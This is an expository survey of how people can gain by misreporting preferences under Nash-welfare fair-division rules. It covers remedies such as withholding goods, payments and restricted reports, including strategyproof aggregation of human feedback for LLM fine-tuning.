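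As Kıbrıs recounts in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002), Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two people split one good by the Nash solution, each does best to claim the least risk aversion the rules allow, whatever the other claims. If the rules allow any degree of risk aversion but no love of risk, both claim to be risk-neutral, they split the good equally, and the designer learns nothing about either person's true attitude to risk.

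That outcome is hard to call bad, because honest reports gave person 1 less only for being cautious, and lying restores equality. Gómez describes the result as biased toward the more cautious party, since someone already neutral toward risk has no room to exaggerate.

The result also depends on the ban on claiming to love risk. Gómez drops the ban and has a coin toss decide who gets everything if the claims are so extreme that the possible pairs of utilities no longer form a convex set. No single report is then best whatever the other person does, and in the example person 1 could end up with anything from a quarter to a half of the good. If there is no coin toss, the Nash solution gives everyone at least half of the utility they report for the whole good. Person 2 can exploit this by committing first to the claim that they would need three quarters of the good to get half the utility of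 having all of it. Person 1 must then choose between a quarter of the good and the coin toss, which are equally good to them.

A designer can avoid this by allowing only risk-averse claims, but if the predictable result is an equal split, announcing one would be simpler.

### The most that one liar can gain

When people divide goods whose values add up, no one can more than double their utility by lying to a rule that maximizes Nash welfare. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) extends this earlier result from separate items to a varied resource such as land. Such a resource gives people more ways to lie, because they can misreport where one kind of land ends and another begins.

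The same limit holds when people choose one outcome that they all share, such as a budget for public projects. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove this for any concave utility functions, so it covers lies about curvature as well. Let p be the outcome if all n people are honest and q the outcome after one of them lies. Because p maximizes the true product, the proportional gains and losses from moving to q cannot add up to more than zero, which means that

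$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{u_j(q)}{u_j(p)} \le n$$

The liar's ratio cannot exceed 2. If it did, the ratios of the other n − 1 people would have to total less than n − 2. But one person's report, true or false, cannot reduce the product of the others' utilities below 1/e (about 37%) of the most they could reach without that person, so the others' ratios multiply to at least 1/e. Positive numbers with that product total at least $(n-1)e^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is always more than n − 2. With eleven people, for instance, the other ten ratios would have to total less than 9, but they total at least about 9.05.

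Aziz and colleagues also show that no coalition can more than double every member's utility by lying, the same limit an individual faces.

Switching to a slightly different objective, such as a power mean with an exponent just below 1, doesn't reduce the possible gain, even though an exponent of exactly 1, which adds up approvals, is strategyproof for shared budgets. For every rule that maximizes the sum of a strictly concave function of each person's utility, Aziz and colleagues construct cases in which someone can come arbitrarily close to doubling their utility by misreporting.

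### When everyone misreports

If everybody lies, the designer maximizes a product of false utilities, but the result is often better than one might fear. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people who divide several goods and can report any increasing, concave utility function, together with a way of breaking ties. Sobel proved that if a market gives both people equal incomes and lets neither ask for more of a good than exists, any market outcome for their true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game.

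They can reach such an outcome by both reporting the market prices as their values. In the first example with two items, the prices under honest reports are equal, so both people report 0.5 and 0.5. Because these reports are identical, they don't determine the division, and the tie-break gives each person their favorite item.

But the limit on what buyers may ask for allows many other outcomes. For example, both people could report 0.2 and 0.8. The prices are then $0.40 and $1.60, and person 1 can afford all of item 1 and 37.5% of item 2. Their true utilities are 0.875 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2. If both report 0.8 and 0.2 instead, these utilities are reversed. In each case, neither person can gain by changing only their own report, and the designer receives identical reports from two people with opposite tastes.

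Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, show that this pattern holds whenever two buyers with additive utilities divide goods in such a market. In every equilibrium, both buyers report the same relative values, and the outcome is Pareto optimal under their true values. Each buyer does best in the equilibrium where they copy the other's report and the other reports truthfully. With three or more buyers, some equilibria are not Pareto optimal.

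Kıbrıs extends the link with market outcomes to larger groups and to groups that jointly pay for a public good. These results apply to equilibria in which people report linear utilities, and assume that everyone prefers a bundle with some of every good to one that lacks a good. Kıbrıs also gives an example without that assumption, in which two people who share a public good reach an inefficient equilibrium, though under a bargaining rule that makes one of them a dictator.

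Brânzei and colleagues measure how much Nash welfare a group can lose by comparing the true Nash welfare of the worst equilibrium with the maximum attainable. When utilities are additive, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum. In the two-item example, the equilibrium achieves at least 83%, since the geometric mean of 0.875 and 0.5 is 0.66 and the maximum is 0.8.

They also describe a family of cases where Nash welfare falls to about 69% of its maximum. About 37% of the people each want a single good that others barely care about. Nearly everyone else has a good of their own that faces little competition. They hide their interest in it and spend almost their whole budget on the first group's goods. The first group's members keep only 37% of what they want, which reduces Nash welfare by a factor of $0.37^{0.37}$, or about 0.69. Those who misreport gain almost nothing, because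 they hardly value what they take.

The losses can be far worse when goods are useful only in fixed combinations, as when a computing job needs both memory and processor time. With n people, the worst equilibrium may then achieve only 1/n of the best Nash welfare, or a tenth for ten people. The fraction can't be lower when utilities are concave and budgets are equal, because each person in an equilibrium then gets at least 1/n of the utility they would get from owning everything, as Brânzei and colleagues show.

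The trading post, an old market design, does much better with such combinations. People divide their budgets among the goods instead of reporting values, and they get a share of each good in proportion to what they spent on it. In equilibrium, they get at least half of the best possible Nash welfare for any concave utilities, and almost all of it when they need fixed combinations. Brânzei and colleagues attribute the improvement to how prices change: people can affect a good's price only by spending money on it, while a false report can change prices even for goods that the liar doesn't buy.

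The trading post may have no equilibrium when only one person wants a good. That person keeps cutting their spending on it to free up money for other goods, but loses the good if they spend nothing.

### Lies that need no information about others

Most of the lies so far are risky for someone who can't predict the other reports. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, look for lies that would still attract such a person. They call a manipulation obvious if, across everything the others might report, its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of honesty, or its best outcome is better than the best outcome of honesty. They prove that every rule that maximizes Nash welfare for indivisible goods allows obvious manipulations, even if it breaks ties at random.

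In their example with three people, person 1 values four goods at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If person 1 reports honestly, the worst possible outcome is getting only the third good, worth 2. This happens if person 2 wants only the second good and person 3 values the first at 2, the fourth at 1 and the others at zero. Giving person 3 the first and fourth goods makes the product of utilities 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Moving the first good to person 1 would lower it to 5.9 × 1 × 1 = 5.9.

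Person 1 can instead report values of 2, 2, 1 and 1. Against the same two people, they then get the third and fourth goods, worth 2.9 to them, and no other reports from those two can leave them with less. To see why, suppose person 1 had only the third good and someone else had the first and fourth. Adding the fourth good would double person 1's reported utility, and adding the first would triple it. The rule would leave both goods with the other person only if giving up the fourth would take at least half of that person's utility and giving up the first at least two thirds. Together, those losses exceed their whole utility. With honest values, the corresponding losses are about 31% and 66%, which add up to less than 100%, so both are possible at once.

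Psomas and Verma show that a sum-maximizing rule can avoid obvious manipulations when there are at least three people and each person's values add up to the same total, but this doesn't make the rule better than maximizing Nash welfare. It passes the worst-case part of the test because any report might leave a person with nothing, so no lie can improve the worst outcome. Nash welfare gives honest people some protection, and in this example the lie increases that protection. Psomas and Verma also find rules that are EF1, Pareto optimal and free of obvious manipulations, but these rules can't always maximize Nash welfare.

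The problem doesn't arise for divisible goods, where the Nash rule is Pareto optimal and guarantees honest people their proportional share. A liar can't be sure of more, because if everyone else reported the liar's true values, a proportional rule would leave the liar with at most 1/n of the total value. In the first example, person 1 is sure of at least 0.5 by reporting honestly, but could get 0.154 or less by reporting 0.3 and 0.7.

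### Why yes-or-no reports are different

*Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that the maximum Nash welfare (MNW) rule is group-strategyproof when people value every good at either 0 or 1. This means that no group can lie in a way that makes every member better off. The rule is also EF1, Pareto optimal and quick to compute.

When several allocations tie for the largest product, the rule must break the tie using a fixed order of people, doing as well as possible for the first person, then for the next, and so on. It must also never hand out a good that nobody claims to like.

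The second detail helps explain why lying fails. People receive only goods they claim to like, and each counts as 1, so a liar's bundle always looks at least as valuable as it is. The lies in the earlier examples worked because they made someone's bundle look less valuable than it was.

In the case where person 1 wants only item 1 and person 2 likes both items equally, person 2 gained by cutting their reported value for item 2 from 0.5 to 0.01. If people can report only yes or no for each item, the nearest equivalent is to say no to item 2. Person 2 would then get half of item 1 but lose all of item 2, which is a net loss. If the rule gave away unclaimed goods, person 2 might get item 2 back and could again gain from the lie.

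Claiming to want extra goods doesn't help either. With 0-1 values, maximizing the product also gives priority to the people who are worst off. The rule may give the liar some of the useless goods they claimed and count them as a benefit, so the liar looks better off and gets lower priority for the goods they do want.

Some extensions keep this protection. Halpern and colleagues show that a lottery over MNW allocations can make people's expected shares envy-free while preserving group strategyproofness. *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* (2022) proves the corresponding result for people with unequal entitlements, where each person's utility is raised to a power. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026), a later paper that shares its main title with Halpern and colleagues' paper, identifies which rules for two people satisfy strategyproofness, EF1 and several technical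 conditions, and shows that they all maximize Nash welfare.

But the exception is narrow. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each good can have even three possible values, the only strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule is a serial dictatorship, in which one person takes everything they want, then the next person chooses from what is left. Limiting each person to two values doesn't prevent profitable lies either if people can choose the values, as the lie that raised 1 to 8 shows. With a baseline other than an empty bundle, people may also gain by claiming to like more items than they do.

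Letting people choose the two values they report is safe in the special case where everyone must receive exactly one item, or chances of different items that add up to one. A person's expected utility then depends only on their chance of getting an item they like. Aziz and Brown show that the designer can therefore convert every report to yes or no and keep the protection against misreporting.

The theorem also assumes that people are indifferent among the goods they like, and asking for yes-or-no answers doesn't make this true. In the first example, both people place some value on both items, so both might say yes to both. The rule could then give each person the item they like less, for a utility of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Someone who foresees this will say yes only to their favorite.

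Finally, the protection disappears when everyone shares the outcome. Suppose six residents divide a budget among a library, a park, a pool, a theater and a museum, and each resident's utility is the share that goes to projects they like. Two residents like only the library. Three others each like the park and a different pair from the pool, theater and museum. The sixth likes everything except the park. If everyone reports honestly, Nash welfare puts half of the money into the library and half into the park, and each resident has utility 1/2.

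The sixth resident then hides their interest in the library. The library's share falls to a third, and the other four projects get a sixth each. The sixth resident can still use the library, so their true utility rises to 1/3 + 3/6 = 5/6. The two residents who like only the library drop from 1/2 to 1/3. If the library were a private good, the sixth resident would get none of it after denying any interest.

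This example comes from the proof by Aziz and colleagues that such gains can approach a factor of two. They also simulated groups of 100 voters and ten projects, using three models of how people's approvals might vary. Under the Nash rule, at least one voter could gain by lying in every simulated case, but the largest gain available to any voter averaged only 11–18%. Under a rule that put the worst-off first, the largest gain averaged about 74%. To find their best lie, voters would also need to know how everyone else was voting.

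## What it costs to make truthful reporting the best choice

When a designer maximizes Nash welfare, people can gain by lying about how much they value some goods relative to others, because they don't bear the losses their lies cause. Auctions often solve this by charging each bidder for the harm they do to the others. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) shows how to do the same without money, by discarding part of what each person would have received.

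### The Partial Allocation mechanism

Their mechanism divides goods among n people in three steps:

1. Find the allocation x* with the largest product of reported utilities.
2. For each person i, remove i and find the allocation $x^{-i}$ with the largest product for everyone else.
3. Give person i a fraction $f_i$ of each good in their bundle from x*, and discard the rest.

The fraction is the others' product with person i present, divided by their product with person i absent:

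$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} u_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j \ne i} u_j(x^{-i})}$$

It can't exceed 1, because the others could always ignore person i's share and keep what they have in x*.

In the earlier example, person 1 values two items at 0.8 and 0.2, and person 2 values them at 0.2 and 0.8. Person 2 would get both items if alone, for a utility of 1, so person 1 keeps a fraction equal to person 2's utility in x*. The table shows the result if person 1 tells a lie that would raise their utility under plain Nash welfare.

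| Person 1's report | True value of the full bundle | Fraction kept | Person 1's final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (honest) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.49 |

The lie still gets person 1 a better bundle, but it hurts person 2 so much that person 1 keeps far less of it.

To see why no lie can work, we multiply person i's utility in x* by the fraction they keep:

$$f_i\,u_i(x^*) = \frac{\prod_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j \ne i} u_j(x^{-i})}$$

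Person i's report has no effect on the denominator, so person i does best when the product in the numerator, calculated with their true utility, is as large as possible. An honest report makes the designer maximize that product. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

Taking logarithms shows the link with payments. The logarithm of person i's final utility is

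$$\ln u_i(x^*) - \Big(\sum_{j \ne i} \ln u_j(x^{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \ln u_j(x^*)\Big)$$

The part in parentheses is the harm that person i's presence does to the others, measured in logarithms. Economists call such a charge a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. In an auction for one painting, the winner pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the runner-up would have gained from the painting. Instead of collecting money, the Partial Allocation mechanism withholds some of the goods a person would have received and gives them to nobody.

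Cole and colleagues also prove that nobody envies another person's reduced bundle when values are additive. Small errors in the software weaken the protection against lying only slightly. If the program always finds a product within 1% of the best, a lie can raise someone's utility by about 2% at most.

### How much the mechanism throws away

If n people with equal claims want a single item, Nash welfare gives each of them 1/n of it. Without person i, each of the others would get 1/(n − 1). Person i's presence therefore multiplies each of the other n − 1 shares by (n − 1)/n, and person i keeps

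$$f_i = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

| People | Fraction of a fair share that each keeps | Part of the item that nobody gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4/9 | 56% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% |
| very many | 1/e, or about 37% | 63% |

With only one item, people would have no relative values to lie about, so the designer could split it equally. The fractions are the same when people value many items in the same proportions, but then they do have something to lie about. The mechanism discards the most when people's tastes are most alike, and nothing when everyone wants different items, because then nobody's presence harms anyone else.

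The mechanism guarantees everyone at least 1/e of their utility in the Nash-optimal allocation. At that allocation, the proportional gains and losses from any change sum to at most zero. Removing person i is a 100% loss for them, so the others' proportional gains can total at most 100%. The product of the others' utilities grows most when they all gain equally, and even then only by a factor of $(1 + \frac{1}{n-1})^{n-1}$, which is always less than e.

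Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their Nash utility, which is 3/4 for two people, 2/3 for three and close to 1/2 for large groups. In their proof, each person has a different favorite item that makes up about half of the total value they place on all the items. The rest comes from many small items that everyone values alike. When everyone reports honestly, maximizing Nash welfare gives each person their favorite and 1/n of the small items, or about 1/2 + 1/(2n) of the total value.

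Now suppose one person claims to value every item equally. Nash welfare would give them their favorite and all the small items, which is nearly everything. A rule that guarantees a fraction ρ of the Nash utility must give them about ρ of those items, and so about ρ of at least one item. The proof takes that item to be their true favorite. That makes the lie worth about ρ of the total value to them, so honesty must be worth at least as much. Anyone could tell the same lie, so the rule must give everyone at least that much when all are honest. But the Nash outcome is Pareto optimal, so they can't all get more than it gives them, and ρ can't exceed 1/2 + 1/(2n).

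A designer can do better when many people compete for every item. Cole and colleagues' other mechanism gives everyone one dollar of play money and raises the prices of items that too many people want, until each person can spend their whole dollar on a single item that gives them the most value for money. If every item would cost at least $9 in the Nash-optimal market, everyone gets at least 90% of their Nash utility. Their example is Czechoslovakia's privatization in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

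### What a designer can withhold

The Partial Allocation mechanism needs each person's utility to be zero when they receive nothing, because keeping half a bundle must leave a person with half its value. If someone's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, half the bundle is worth 71% as much as all of it. The designer could correct for this curve if it were known, but people can lie about it. A lottery avoids the problem because a person who receives the whole bundle with probability $f_i$, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of $f_i u_i$ whatever the curve.

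An incorrect zero is harder to fix. Suppose the designer adds a constant c to person i's utility, as some methods do with learned rewards. The designer then maximizes a product that contains $u_i + c$, while person i wants to maximize the product with $u_i$ instead. Different allocations can maximize the two products, so person i can again gain by lying.

*A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where each of n people must get one of n houses. Withholding houses would leave people homeless while houses stood empty, so the mechanism withholds only part of a person's improvement over a house chosen at random. The designer can't promise all n people a random house and also improve on it, because those promises would already use up every house. The mechanism therefore starts with a random half of the people, who can choose from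 all the houses, and then repeats the process with the remaining people and whatever is left of the houses.

This mechanism also guarantees each person a fraction of their Nash utility. The fraction shrinks as the group grows, but more slowly than any power of n. Under any rule that uses only rankings, someone's fraction can fall roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Withholding is more difficult when a decision is shared, because the designer must be able to exclude individuals. A town can't apply 80% of a speed limit to one resident. In the earlier example, where six residents divide a budget among a library, a park and three other projects, the sixth can raise their utility from 1/2 to 5/6 by denying any interest in the library. If the town can turn residents away from the facilities, the Partial Allocation mechanism would bar the sixth resident from about 10% of their visits after an honest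 report and 60% after the lie. Their utility would then be 0.45 if they were honest and 0.33 if they lied.

A developer could do something similar with a language model that several groups share. Each group's utility would be its gain over a fallback model. The developer would answer a fraction $f_i$ of group i's requests with the shared model and the rest with the fallback. The proof of truthfulness and the guarantee of 1/e still apply if the developer can randomize between policies and no candidate policy makes any group worse off than the fallback. But this exclusion is hard to defend, because giving a group worse answers doesn't improve anyone else's. It also fails if the group can get around it, or if the model affects people who never use it.

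### When nobody can be excluded

People who rate a model's answers usually share that model with everyone else. Existing methods for learning from their ratings are not strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when a method maximizes the sum of rewards, a single dishonest labeler can reduce the group's total welfare almost to zero. In their example, one answer has a feature that nobody cares about. The dishonest labeler claims to care about it intensely, so the method chooses that answer, which the labeler only slightly prefers and which is worthless to everyone else.

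They also prove that making the method strategyproof can be just as bad. In the worst case, any strategyproof method for k labelers achieves only 1/k of the best possible total reward, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must either always obey the same voter or always choose from a fixed pair of options. A strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds.

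Suppose each of k labelers has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all value one compromise answer at just under 1. The compromise has a total value of almost k, but a rule that lets one labeler decide picks that labeler's favorite, whose total value is about 1. A rule limited to two answers will probably miss the compromise if there are many candidates.

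The result is no better when measured by Nash welfare. Obeying a fixed labeler leaves everyone else with almost nothing, so the geometric mean is close to zero. Obeying one of k labelers chosen at random gives each labeler an expected utility of about 1/k, or 1% for 100 labelers. If the designer could exclude individuals, the Partial Allocation mechanism would choose the compromise and withhold nothing, because the remaining labelers would still choose it if any one were absent. So the loss in this example comes from having no way to penalize one labeler without penalizing the rest.

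Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming more about the problem. As in Zhong and colleagues' method, a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The new method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately, using the values that make that labeler's choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Find the range of weights that are plausible given each labeler's data.
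3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights, and do this for every plausible combination.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians, and pick the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three labelers give answer length weights of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. The median is −0.1, so the method favors short answers. The first labeler could raise their weight to 100 without changing the median, though that would raise an average. Reporting a negative weight could only move the median further from what they want.

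This reasoning requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Under that condition, the method would be strategyproof if the weights were known exactly. With real comparisons, estimation errors can let a labeler gain by lying. The most a labeler can gain is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves this bound. The bound also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover all possible policies, not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

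With $k$ labelers and $n$ comparisons from each, the bound on the loss in average reward grows with $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$. Doubling the number of labelers shrinks the first term, but each labeler must then provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

These assumptions are demanding. An answer can't be as short as possible and also cover every detail, so developers often can't adjust features independently. The bound also depends on the median weight being close to the average when there are many labelers, which isn't true if opinions are lopsided. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 but the median stays at −1 however many people the developer asks. Like Nash welfare, the median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how much people care.

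### Charging groups for their influence

A developer who can collect money can also use payments to make truthful reporting the best choice. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. The company maximizes the sum of the groups' rewards, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much, and charges each group for how much its presence lowers that objective for everyone else.

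An example in dollars, ignoring the penalty, shows how the charge works. Suppose models X and Y are worth $4 and $3 to group 1, and $2 and $5 to group 2. The company picks Y, which has the larger total. Group 1 pays nothing, because group 2 would have chosen Y anyway. Group 2 pays $1, because group 1 alone would have chosen X, which is worth $1 more to it. If group 1 multiplies its reported values by 10, the company picks X instead. Group 1 gains $1 from the change but pays the $3 that group 2 loses.

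To calculate a group's charge exactly, the company has to train another model without that group, so n groups require n additional training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but can leave the company owing a group money. The company could also reuse saved versions of the main model, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty.

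The researchers tested the charges on versions of Llama-2 7B, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. They also tested them on a similar conflict over summaries. Groups that exaggerated their size or their differences from the other group got a model they liked better. Once groups had to pay, in every case honesty was the most profitable of the strategies tested. The researchers chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report, and they tested only these two kinds of lie.

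Sun and colleagues state that their payment method doesn't work for Nash welfare, because the method requires an objective that is a sum of the groups' values. Nash welfare can be written as a sum of logarithms, but a bill reduces a group's utility itself, not the logarithm of that utility. Suppose a model is worth $100 to a group, and the Partial Allocation mechanism would let the group keep 80% of that value. The equivalent bill is $20. If the group divides all its reported values by 10, the Nash outcome and the 80% stay the same, but the bill falls to $2, so scale matters again and groups gain by understating their values.

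Withholding a fifth of a bundle removes a fifth of its value, whatever unit that value is measured in. This is why Cole and colleagues see discarding goods as an advantage when the designer doesn't know people's scales. Payments require a common unit, and if that unit is money, groups with larger budgets can buy more influence.

Influence can also serve as a reward for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who give feedback repeatedly, and calls a mechanism truthful if honest feedback earns each worker more long-term influence or payment than lying does. But future influence can't motivate someone who cares about only one decision.

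### Limiting what people can report

A designer can also give people fewer ways to lie. When people can answer only yes or no for each good, Nash welfare with suitable tie-breaking is strategyproof. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024) extends this approach to goods that can each have one of two fixed values. Its rule modifies a Nash-optimal allocation of fractions of goods, so the guarantee of strategyproofness doesn't extend to plain Nash welfare.

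*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies human feedback in which labelers can report only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. In the limit where each labeler always makes the same choice in the same comparison, RLHF approaches a strategyproof form of voting on separate issues. In ordinary RLHF, a labeler can also manipulate the result by changing how often they choose each answer.

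Restricting reports works best when people's real preferences fit the form, which is why yes-or-no answers can fail when someone likes two items unequally.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Is honesty always best? | What the designer gives up | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Nash welfare | No, though with additive goods a lie can at most double the liar's utility | With additive goods, up to half of the best Nash welfare if everyone misreports | A fair zero |
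| Withholding | Yes | Up to 63% of each person's Nash utility | A way to exclude individuals, and a true zero at receiving nothing |
| Payments | Yes, when maximizing a sum | Independence from scale, and the computing cost of extra training runs | Money, and values in a common unit |
| Restricted reports | Yes, in special cases | Information about how much people care | Preferences that fit the permitted answers |

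Withholding goods to encourage honest reports can leave people worse off than letting them misreport. In the example with two items, each person gets 0.64 with withholding. Without it, both may misreport and still get 0.8 each. Even in an unequal equilibrium where they get 0.875 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.66, compared with 0.64 under withholding, although the worse-off person would prefer 0.64. Brânzei and colleagues add that many real settings don't allow a designer to leave goods unused.

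The case for withholding is stronger when goods are useful only in fixed combinations. With n people, misreporting can then reduce Nash welfare to 1/n of its maximum, or 1% for 100 people, while withholding still guarantees everyone at least 37% of their Nash utility. Truthful reports are also valuable if the designer needs them for another purpose. For example, the Czechoslovak government wanted its auction to reveal market prices for the firms as well as distribute the shares, and false bids would have distorted those prices.
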